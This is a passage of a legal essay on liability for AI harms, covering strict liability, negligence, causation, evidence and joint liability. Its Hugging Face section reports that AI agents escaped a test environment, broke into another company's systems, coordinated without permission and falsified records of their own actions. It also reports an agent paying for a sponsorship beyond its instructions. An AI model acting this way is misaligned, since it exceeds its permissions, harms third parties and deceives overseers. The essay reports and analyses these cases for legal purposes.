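Common usage is a more serious obstacle. Training frontier models looks uncommon because only a handful of companies do it, but running them looks common because so many people and businesses do. The commentary to the *Restatement (Third)* treats supplying electricity as common even where a single company provides it, since the wires reach most buildings. A developer would make the same argument about AI. Desai thinks lawyers could reply that a rogue system is not something most people have. But the best agents on sale already seem to pass Aguirre's three-part test, and that reply becomes weaker as they gain customers. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities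 to spread to many more developers, which would make even training such models harder to call uncommon.

The factor about place mattered for reservoirs and explosives but adds little here, because a model in a remote data centre can attack a hospital as easily as one in a city. The value of the activity will usually favour the developer, because few judges will want to rule that AI's dangers outweigh its worth. The victim's best reply would be that if tools without strong autonomy can supply most of the medical and scientific benefits, the judge should weigh only the extra value of autonomy against its extra danger.

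Misuse fits the doctrine worst of all. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the judge considers the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care, and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan shows that courts have reasoned this way about guns. They have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable, on the ground that the danger lies in improper use. On this view, the doctrine would cover a system that attacked a power grid on its own initiative but might not cover one that did so on a criminal's instructions.

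These problems make it unlikely that many courts would adopt the classification unprompted, but a legislature can enact it by statute. Under the model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), developing, training and releasing a frontier model would be abnormally dangerous, but strict liability would apply only to catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. The bill's full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) also bars the defence that a model acted autonomously or contrary to its design.

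The bill is much narrower than Aguirre's plan. It exempts companies that host models, and victims of an accident that killed 99 people would still have to rely on existing law. It also excludes any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however dangerous.

### What US law provides without a new statute

According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. To prove negligence, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The injury must also be closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause).

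Foreseeability can matter at several of these steps, and AI agents make it harder to establish. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship while he slept. No developer could have predicted that exact mistake. Some scholars reply that it is enough to foresee the general type of failure, such as an agent exceeding its instructions. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the blame between developer and user.

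*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that judges use broad, plaintiff-friendly categories to decide whether a developer owed a duty, without studying how predictable each accident was. They would keep the detailed inquiry for breach and proximate cause, so that liability did not spread too far. The article argues that developers partly choose how opaque their systems are, because they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability. That is a fair reason not to let them benefit from the opacity, although it is far from clear that anyone could build an equally capable system that was easy to predict. A California law, AB 316, already rules out the cruder defence that the AI acted autonomously, as Yao explains.

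Developers may also escape liability when other people misuse their systems. Courts have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold driving licences, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly. Weil thinks a developer that did the standard tests before release would probably not be liable if somebody got round the safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. In a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey considered developers' exposure to liability significant but uncertain, and expected it to vary between states. They also warned that developers who fall short of the industry's leading safety practices could face greater liability.

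Negligence law also doesn't cover many purely financial and emotional losses. Ramakrishnan says that if a carelessly built sales agent defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against the developer under existing doctrine. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

Product liability may offer another route, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Even if a model counts as a product, liability may not be very strict. Most model failures would be design defects, because every copy shares them. According to *How Should AI Liability Work?*, the 1998 Restatement on product liability moved design claims towards a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, which is close to negligence. Product law is also hard to apply to models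 that the developer never sold, such as one it used internally or one that was stolen.

Making product liability stricter could discourage developers from adding safety measures. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that developers write safety measures as goals, such as "do not crash". Every crash then departs from what the developer intended, so it counts as a malfunction however good the design was. He calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Aguirre's regime would avoid this problem, because the developer of a covered system would be liable whether or not it had installed the safety measure.

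### Care and activity

Economists separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. In the driving example from *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), the care level is how cautiously someone drives each mile, and the activity level is how many miles they drive. The economist Steven Shavell argues that negligence law governs only the care level, while strict liability governs the activity level too. Suppose a truck driver takes a long route to the grocery store because the scenery is nicer. If he drives carefully but hits a pedestrian, few courts would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability he would have to pay for the injury, so he has a reason to consider whether the scenery is worth the extra danger.

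For AI, the corresponding question is whether to build the system at all. A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still face a 0.1% chance that its system will do $1 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $1 billion, on a project that would earn $600 million. Under negligence, if a court looks only at the precautions, the developer expects to pay no damages and would build the system. It would not build it under strict liability, because it would expect to lose $400 million overall.

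Strict liability works only if the developer can pay. A developer with $200 billion in assets can lose no more than that in the disaster, so its expected payment falls to $200 million and it builds the system after all. In this example, strict liability stops the project only if the developer has more than $600 billion to lose.

Shavell's reasoning does not depend on whether an activity is unusual, and he considers it a mistake to restrict strict liability to uncommon activities. If he is right, common usage is a poor reason to exempt AI, even though a court following the *Restatement (Third)* would have to accept that reason.

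### Could a court call the decision to build negligent?

Weil's case for strict liability rests largely on this gap in negligence law. He writes that if he hits someone with his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts likewise to examine a developer's tests and safeguards without asking whether it should have trained the model at all. In a July 2026 manuscript, he says that when harm comes from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

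Ramakrishnan disagrees, saying that a court can find a company negligent for carrying on an activity at all if nobody can do it without unreasonable risk. In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also does not expect juries to sympathise with a company that released a dangerous model and then said that nobody could have prevented what the model did. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defence against a claim over a model's dangerously misaligned behaviour.

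Ramakrishnan seems right about what the law allows. In the $1 trillion example, a victim could argue that a $600 million project did not justify a $1 billion risk. The developer would stop if it thought the chance of losing that argument was above 60%. But after the disaster, the jury would have to estimate how likely the disaster had looked beforehand and how much good the system would have done. The developer has better information on both points, and strict liability makes it use that information when deciding whether to build. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) agrees with Aguirre that strict liability is the easier rule for a court to apply.

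He also thinks strict liability would encourage more safety research than negligence liability would. A company that owes only reasonable care can stop improving safety once it has adopted the established methods. If it must pay for every accident, it gains from finding a better method, even one no court would have required.

Strict liability could reduce one public benefit of negligence trials, which is that victims have to find out what went wrong inside the company. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Bad publicity from such allegations can deter a company more than the damages do. But victims would still have reason to look for misconduct under strict liability, because they could also ask for punitive damages.

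Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. When a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a child to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour. A bolder version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Making negligence easier to prove would help many of the people now suing over chatbots, but it would do less about a catastrophe caused by the model of a developer that had been careful, which is the case where Weil most wants strict liability.

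Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices could already hold AI companies to account in civil courts. Criminal laws, including those against hacking, were less certain because some require proof of intent. Roll Call reports that he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

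Ohm praised the common law for its ability to adapt, but adaptation takes time, so Weil wants legislation. A company responds to the liability it expects, so it needs to know the rule before it decides whether to build. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, announced a weaker bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design. Recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk, is harder to prove than negligence.

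### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they do to other people, without paying them for all the good they do. Suppose the project in the earlier example also brings $900 million in benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The total benefit is then $1.5 billion, against an expected harm of $1 billion, so the public is better off if the project goes ahead, but strict liability would still stop it. A court applying negligence could count the wider benefits and find the decision to proceed reasonable.

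In the classic English case, *Powell v Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the engine could not earn enough to pay for the damage it did, it was a public mischief and ought to be suppressed. This assumes that the owner's earnings measure the engine's value, and Ramakrishnan denies that earnings measure the value of AI. He gives vaccines as a warning, because liability has probably driven some useful ones off the market.

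Weil's better answer, which Shavell shares, is to keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. A grant of $900 million would once again make the project in the example worth building. Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, and Weil considers letting developers impose risks on other people for free to be a poorly aimed subsidy.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect a model's day-to-day behaviour. For example, a developer might be deciding whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers bring in $2 million, do $30 million of good that the developer cannot charge for, and lead to $10 million of harm when people misuse them. A subsidised developer would still block the answers, because doing so saves it $8 million and it keeps the subsidy either way. Only a subsidy for that particular feature would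 change the decision, and no agency could run such a detailed scheme.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for every harm, and so against Aguirre's version. It is a much weaker argument against the Future of Life Institute's model bill, under which a developer would not be strictly liable for scattered overdoses. In a statement to the US Senate, Mackenzie Arnold also proposed limiting strict liability by type of harm. He would make AI developers and some operators strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) likewise makes strict liability one of several rules for different uses and harms.

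Another way to narrow the rule is to apply it only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. An agent that can attack a water company on its own surely would, but he asks whether one that only finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. A judge would have to compare risks and benefits, much as in a negligence case. The limits based on harm avoid most of that dispute, because a court can count deaths more easily than it can judge how dangerous a capability is.

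Ball (2025) makes the broadest objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He regards AI as a foundation for nearly all other activity, like electricity, and says it would make no sense to sue a power company because a customer misused its electricity. But AI developers can train models to refuse some requests and can monitor for suspicious use, whereas a power company cannot supply electricity that runs other tools but not a burglar's drill. Weil draws the same contrast between AI and guns, since nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder.

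Ball also predicts that any liability regime for frontier AI would amount to strict liability in practice. Juries may be reluctant to find that a company took reasonable care after its product has killed a thousand people. If he is right, a strict liability statute would change less than its supporters hope, at least for the worst disasters.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would duplicate much existing insurance coverage, and that potential victims could lose more from higher insurance costs than they gain in safety. This argument is most persuasive for everyday injuries, which people's own policies may already cover, and less persuasive for a pandemic or a long power grid failure.

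### Small developers and open models

A rule whose costs a trillion-dollar company can absorb may keep a start-up out of the market. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) presents the opposing view of Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas. Frazier argues that differing state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and favours a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

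The Future of Life Institute would exempt start-ups, university researchers and businesses that build on other companies' models. Its bill could even help those businesses. Frontier developers now use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair the underlying model, and the bill would void any contract that made those firms cover the developer's liability. The exemption for start-ups is harder to defend, because a small company can release a dangerous model and has less money to pay for the damage.

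Open-weight developers let anyone download and modify a model, so they cannot withdraw the copies or see what people do with them. The bill would make these developers strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm brings back one of the arguments that strict liability is supposed to avoid, but without that limit a developer would be liable for harm from changes that nobody could have anticipated.

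Ramakrishnan worries that strict liability would suppress open releases that do more good than harm. Suppose an open model is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals use it for some attacks, but defenders use it to prevent more. The developer would be liable for the attacks and would receive nothing for the ones the model helped prevent. Open models also let independent researchers study how AI works, and they reduce the power of a few large companies.

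These benefits are a stronger reason to release a tool that finds bugs than a model that could help design a pathogen, where defenders may not be able to respond in time. Releasing a model to selected users is a compromise. Anthropic, for example, gave a powerful model to organizations that maintain critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely. Strict liability would push developers to do this, which would somewhat disadvantage independent researchers who were not selected.

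## Proving causation and dividing the loss

Even under strict liability, the victim must prove that the developer's system caused the harm, which in a US civil court means showing that it probably did. This could be the hardest part of an AI case, because most of the evidence is on the defendants' computers.

The victim has to identify the system, show that its output or actions led to the harm, and answer any argument that someone else's act was the real cause.

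| What the victim must do | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the system | Network records, account details, the exact model version | The victim has traces of the event; the host and developer have the rest |
| Link it to the harm | Logs of prompts, outputs and actions; the model's saved reasoning; incident reports | Operator, host and developer |
| Deal with other people's acts | The user's instructions and approvals; records of any theft or modification | Operator and developer, sometimes a criminal |

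A victim who can name the product may still not know which version was running at the time. Developers update their models often, and a newer version may not repeat the failure when an expert tries to reproduce it. Even the same version can respond differently, because a model's output is usually partly random. A log of the actual event is therefore much better evidence than a later experiment.

### Linking the system to the harm

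Causation is usually easy to prove when an agent breaks into a company on its own, because the break-in would not have happened without the agent. It is harder to prove when a model advised a person who then did the damage, because the person might have done the same damage without the model.

Suppose a group has a 20% chance of making a pathogen from textbooks and a 30% chance with a model's help. If the group succeeds, the probability that the model made the difference is (30 − 20)/30, or one in three. On those figures alone the victims lose, because they must show that the model more likely than not made the difference. If the help multiplies the chance of success by R, the probability that it made the difference is 1 − 1/R, which exceeds one half only when R exceeds 2. A federal appeals court used this doubling test in 1995 to reject claims that a morning sickness drug had caused birth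 defects.

The developer in this example would pay nothing, even though its system raised the risk by half. The claim could still succeed if a chat log showed that the group was stuck until the model solved a particular problem. Alternatively, a legislature could make the developer pay a third of the loss whenever such a group succeeded. The developer would then pay for the ten percentage points of risk it had added, since a third of 30% is 10%.

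The developer may also argue that somebody else's act broke the chain of causation. This defence is narrower for abnormally dangerous activities than in negligence. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, the person carrying on the activity stays liable even if a stranger's unexpected carelessness or recklessness triggers the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide an earlier theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court still imposed strict liability on the companies responsible for the explosives. A developer whose model was stolen would be in a similar position, but one that sold access to a criminal would be more like the gun sellers whom courts have usually excused. A statute should therefore settle which comparison applies.

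### Discovery and expert testimony

Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can use a process called discovery to demand documents and data from the other and to subpoena outsiders. The demands must be proportionate to the case, and a developer can ask the judge to limit who sees its trade secrets. Judges have made AI companies keep very large records. In 2025, for example, a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

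Discovery helps less when the victim does not know whom to sue. A US court will let the victim sue an unnamed "John Doe" and may allow early subpoenas to internet companies to identify Doe. This works only if the companies still have the records.

A company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Before then, it can usually delete its logs without penalty unless another law requires it to keep them. If it loses data after that point, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the data was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. A developer that routinely deletes its agents' logs after 30 days is therefore safer in court than one that keeps them for years. Strict liability strengthens the incentive to delete logs, because a victim who no longer has to prove fault needs mostly the logs to win.

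Developers may also try to keep their internal investigations private by having lawyers commission them. That can protect the investigators' report, though not the underlying logs. Sometimes even the report isn't protected. In 2020 a federal court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have ordered much the same report without a lawsuit.

The victim will then need an expert to explain the logs. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge can admit the testimony only if it probably rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges applying *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993) consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts accept it. Courts in some states, including New York, rely mainly on whether experts generally accept the method.

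Matching network records is an established discipline and should easily pass as expert evidence. Expert testimony that uses a model's saved reasoning to explain why it acted is easier to challenge, because what a model writes may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A strict liability claim does not depend on that explanation. The Decoder reports that the research organisation METR wants investigators of AI incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such investigations matter for preventing further incidents, but victims can win their claims without them.

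### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test case because Hugging Face published what it knew before anyone had told it who was responsible.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company used an AI model running on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, and could reconstruct what had happened and when. It did not know which model the agents used, or whether the attacker had relied on a commercial service or a model that anyone can download.

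According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security alert on 19 July led the company to examine one of its own tests, where it found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users among the agents' files. It contacted Hugging Face the next day, and the two companies compared records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July. It attributes most of the activity to a research model that it did not intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling.

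Hugging Face then published a 23-page reconstruction, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings, and let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the researchers' six days at OpenAI's offices, where they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent each other. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

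#### How the reports would fare in court

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts Paul Ohm's remark at the September Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would produce something like an indictment containing a confession. Criminal charges would also require proof of intent, but in a civil case Hugging Face could use OpenAI's published account as evidence against OpenAI because it is the company's own statement. To rely on METR's findings, Hugging Face would generally have to call the researchers as witnesses, and OpenAI's lawyers could then question their methods.

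They could ask about several limits on METR's evidence. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the questions in advance. It could also redact non-public information, although METR says its report notes any redaction that was important to its conclusions. Most of the transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. In about 7% of them, the agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions, though the cases METR found were small and easy to spot.

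The researchers also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. METR says these agents made errors that took some time to catch. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft rule for comment that would apply the tests in Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. Under such a rule, a victim who submitted an AI's analysis without a witness would still have to show that it was reliable.

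The gaps cast little doubt on whether OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, because records from two separate companies matched. They would matter more in a dispute over how many agents took part, or why. Aguirre's rule would make that dispute unnecessary if both models counted as covered systems.

OpenAI might instead point to other people's mistakes. Some users had left their credentials exposed online, and the agents exploited flaws in software made by other companies, including Hugging Face. Neither would defeat a strict liability claim under the *Restatement (Second)*. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a jury could reduce Hugging Face's award if the company had been careless about its own security.

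#### What Hugging Face could have proved alone

Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face could have proved that somebody broke in and what the intrusion cost. It could probably also have shown that the intruder was an AI system, but it would have struggled to prove whose system it was.

Hugging Face's best lead was the name of the OpenAI server, which would probably have justified a subpoena. But the name alone does not rule out that a criminal had hijacked the server and was running another company's model on it. Aguirre's rule covers companies that create, provide or host the model that did the harm, so OpenAI could have argued that its only connection was a hijacked server. Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI's internal logs to rebut that argument.

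It might well have obtained them through discovery, but some evidence could have been lost in the meantime. Both companies sensibly rebuilt compromised machines during the clean-up. OpenAI has also locked away the research model, so even METR could not test it.

Many victims would find it much harder to prove what caused their loss than Hugging Face, which has security engineers and the computing power to analyse 17,000 actions in hours. METR's researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI gave them for free. A dental practice that found its patient records gone might have no evidence except an unfamiliar internet address.

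Poor evidence weakens deterrence as well as compensation. A strictly liable company expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm its agents cause if victims can trace only a quarter of it. The company can also lower that fraction by keeping fewer records or saying less after an incident. METR's researchers admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and strict liability would give companies another reason not to invite them.

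### Rules for missing evidence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes companies strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps them in several ways.

If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the law firm Freshfields, the court can also require the defendant to present that evidence in an easily understood form, so that the claimant need not hire an expert to decipher it. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. According to the National Law Review, another presumption applies when technical complexity makes the defect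 or the causal link "excessively difficult" to prove. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely.

That last rule matters most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact. It might change little in a US court, where a probable link is enough. The disclosure rule would be more useful for the US to copy. A US judge can already punish a company that defies a discovery order, but under the directive the company knows beforehand what it stands to lose.

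Hugging Face could not have used the directive, because it is a company and the directive covers only damage to natural persons, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the research model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. National governments must first write the directive into their own law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline.

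In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove. Businesses as well as individuals could have claimed under it. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, a potential claimant could have asked a court to order disclosure before suing. If a defendant in a lawsuit ignored a disclosure order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Some governments found this hard to fit into their legal systems. Belgium told the Council of the EU (2024) that its law had no concept of a "potential claimant".

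The proposal's presumption of causation covered only the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. The claimant still had to prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The presumption would not help a victim under Aguirre's regime, because strict liability makes the link to fault irrelevant but still requires the victim to prove that the system caused the damage.

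The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act already provided a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new act to cover testing and development, which would close the gap the Hugging Face incident exposed.

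#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also present it as a way to preserve forensic records. A company would have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. If the department then issued an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its telemetry (automatic records of its operation). Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

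The duty to preserve records would therefore begin only after the government learned of an incident and decided to act. By then the company might already have deleted the relevant logs in the ordinary course of business.

The bill might not have applied to the July incident. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "structured testing", which is what OpenAI was doing. The department could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached another company's servers, but the text contains no such rule. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology in question to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify, but the unreleased research model would not. Congress could fix both problems with a short amendment. Lieu and Moran cited the incident when they announced the bill on 23 July, but their draft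 dates from 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

The bill exempts the incident reports from federal and state public-records laws, so victims would not see them. The exemption would not itself stop a victim from demanding the company's records in discovery, but the victim would first have to know which company to sue. The bill would help victims much more if the department had to tell them whose system had harmed them.

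#### A duty to keep logs

Yao proposes a rule that would begin earlier, by requiring whichever company controls an agent's logging, whether developer or operator, to keep tamper-evident records of the agent's instructions, actions, approvals and permissions. If the records were missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design, assume that complete records would have helped the victim, or make the company disprove the claim. The victim would not have to show that the company destroyed anything on purpose. The company running the agents would also bear the risk that they falsify records.

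This comes closest to what strict liability needs, because it removes the advantage of deleting logs early. It also reduces privacy, since a personal agent's logs may include medical questions, bank details and love letters. A legislature could limit the duty to covered systems and require companies to encrypt the logs and open them only under a court order.

Even this rule assumes that the victim has found the right company. US courts have sometimes helped victims who could not tell who had harmed them. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove which of them had fired it, so the California Supreme Court made each of the two liable unless that man could show he had not fired it. A victim who had narrowed an attack down to two developers might try the same argument, but both hunters had been careless, whereas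 a developer whose agents had stayed in their test environment would have done nothing comparable.

### Joint and several liability

Suppose a covered system causes $10 billion of damage, and a court holds the developer 60% responsible, the operator 30% and the cloud provider 10%. The developer owes $6 billion but has only $2 billion. If each company owes only its own share, the victims lose the other $4 billion. Under joint and several liability, the operator and the cloud provider must cover that shortfall.

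| | Share | Paid if each owes only its share | Paid if the others cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Operator | 30% | $3 billion | $6 billion |
| Cloud provider | 10% | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| **Victims recover** | | **$6 billion** | **$10 billion** |

The last column assumes that the operator and the cloud provider split the $4 billion gap three to one, in line with their shares. The victims do not have to wait for that split. They can collect $8 billion from the cloud provider alone, which can then seek $6 billion from the operator in contribution, a claim between defendants. If the operator had only $4 billion, the cloud provider would end up paying $4 billion, though it was only 10% responsible for the disaster.

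That seems harsh on the cloud provider, but the alternative is to leave the loss with people who had no responsibility at all.

The developer pays $2 billion in both columns, so the joint rule gives it no direct reason to be more careful. The pressure has to come from its business partners, whose liability doubles in this example. They may charge the developer more, insist on a safety case or refuse to deal with it. This pressure works best when a developer depends on a few large suppliers, and poorly when it owns its data centres and sells directly to the public.

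#### Deciding the shares

In a negligence case, the jury divides responsibility largely by comparing how careless each defendant was. Strict liability leaves no obvious basis for the comparison. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment, juries consider each party's conduct and how closely it was connected to the harm. In *Roverano v John Crane* (2020), Pennsylvania's supreme court instead divided responsibility for a strict liability asbestos claim equally among the defendants. If the court in the AI example did the same, each company's share would be $3.33 billion. The developer could still pay only $2 billion, so victims in a state without the joint rule would recover $8.67 billion.

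Under the first approach, the companies would probably argue about who had been careless, which strict liability is supposed to avoid. They would have the same argument under the joint rule, but among themselves and with access to the logs.

An early settlement can reduce what the victims recover. Suppose the developer settles first and pays its $2 billion. In some states, the court subtracts the amount paid, so the other two companies still owe $8 billion. Other states subtract the developer's share of responsibility, which is $6 billion here. The other two companies then owe only $4 billion, and the victims get $6 billion in total, the same as they would without joint liability. In those states, the victims' lawyers should be very wary of settling first with the company that has the least money.

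#### Contracts between the companies

Companies often agree in advance who will bear a loss. A cloud provider's contract may include an indemnity, which requires the developer to reimburse the provider for any damages it has to pay. Victims can still collect from the provider because they never signed the contract. In the example, the indemnity would be worthless once the developer had spent its $2 billion.

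Operators can also agree to indemnify the developer, which would remove much of the incentive that strict liability was meant to give it. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's model bill, Aguirre's plan does not address these agreements, and a statute based on it probably should.

An injured customer may have signed away the claim in a contract. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The revised EU directive would not help that customer, because it makes the company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries to people but not for lost money.

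#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from the copies that other people run. If the Hugging Face intruder had been using such a copy, the developer could not have provided the other half of the evidence five days later. Investigators would have had to find the intruder's machine. Even then, they might have found a modified copy and needed an expert to show which model it came from.

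The joint rule burdens these developers most, because the person who ran the copy may be untraceable or unable to pay, which leaves the developer as the only party worth suing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Under Aguirre's rule, if the model were a covered system, the developer could owe the whole loss, including the part caused by changes it never saw. The revised EU directive is less strict, since it exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

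#### States that have restricted the rule

Most US states have limited or abolished joint and several liability since the 1980s, largely because it made wealthy defendants who were only slightly at fault pay other defendants' shares. Florida abolished most of it in 2006. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

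In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole loss only if it is more than 50% responsible. This rule doesn't help the victims in the example, because the only company above 50% is the developer, which has run out of money. The victims recover $6 billion, the same as they would with no joint rule.

Some states also let a jury assign responsibility to people who are not in court, including criminals. Suppose a terrorist used the system, and the jury puts 70% of the blame on him. The three companies then share only 30%, and if each owes just its own part, the victims recover at most $3 billion. Even under strict liability, a developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to shift as much blame as possible to the terrorist.

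The revised EU directive takes the opposite approach. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what they owe the victim.

A state that adopted Aguirre's plan would have to say expressly that the joint rule applies to covered systems despite its general law on dividing responsibility. New Jersey and Pennsylvania have made similar exceptions, restricting joint liability for most accidents but keeping it for certain kinds of pollution, where victims also have difficulty working out how much of the damage each company did.

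## Personal liability of executives and directors

Joint and several liability can move a loss from one company to another, but the people who decided to build the system still pay nothing. An executive who approved a dangerous launch does not owe the company's debts merely because she was in charge. Victims also have little reason to sue her, since the company usually has far more money and the case against it is easier to prove.

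Prosecutors also often charge no individuals. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 that spared a company from conviction in the US in return for payments and reforms, and found that prosecutors had charged individuals in only about a third of those cases. Civil suits lead to personal payments even less often. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found 13 cases in 25 years of US litigation in which outside directors of public companies (directors who are not also managers) had paid anything from their own pockets.

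Aguirre would make leaders personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. US and British law can already hold them personally liable in several ways, some of which require less proof of fault than his proposal would.

### How the law reaches individuals now

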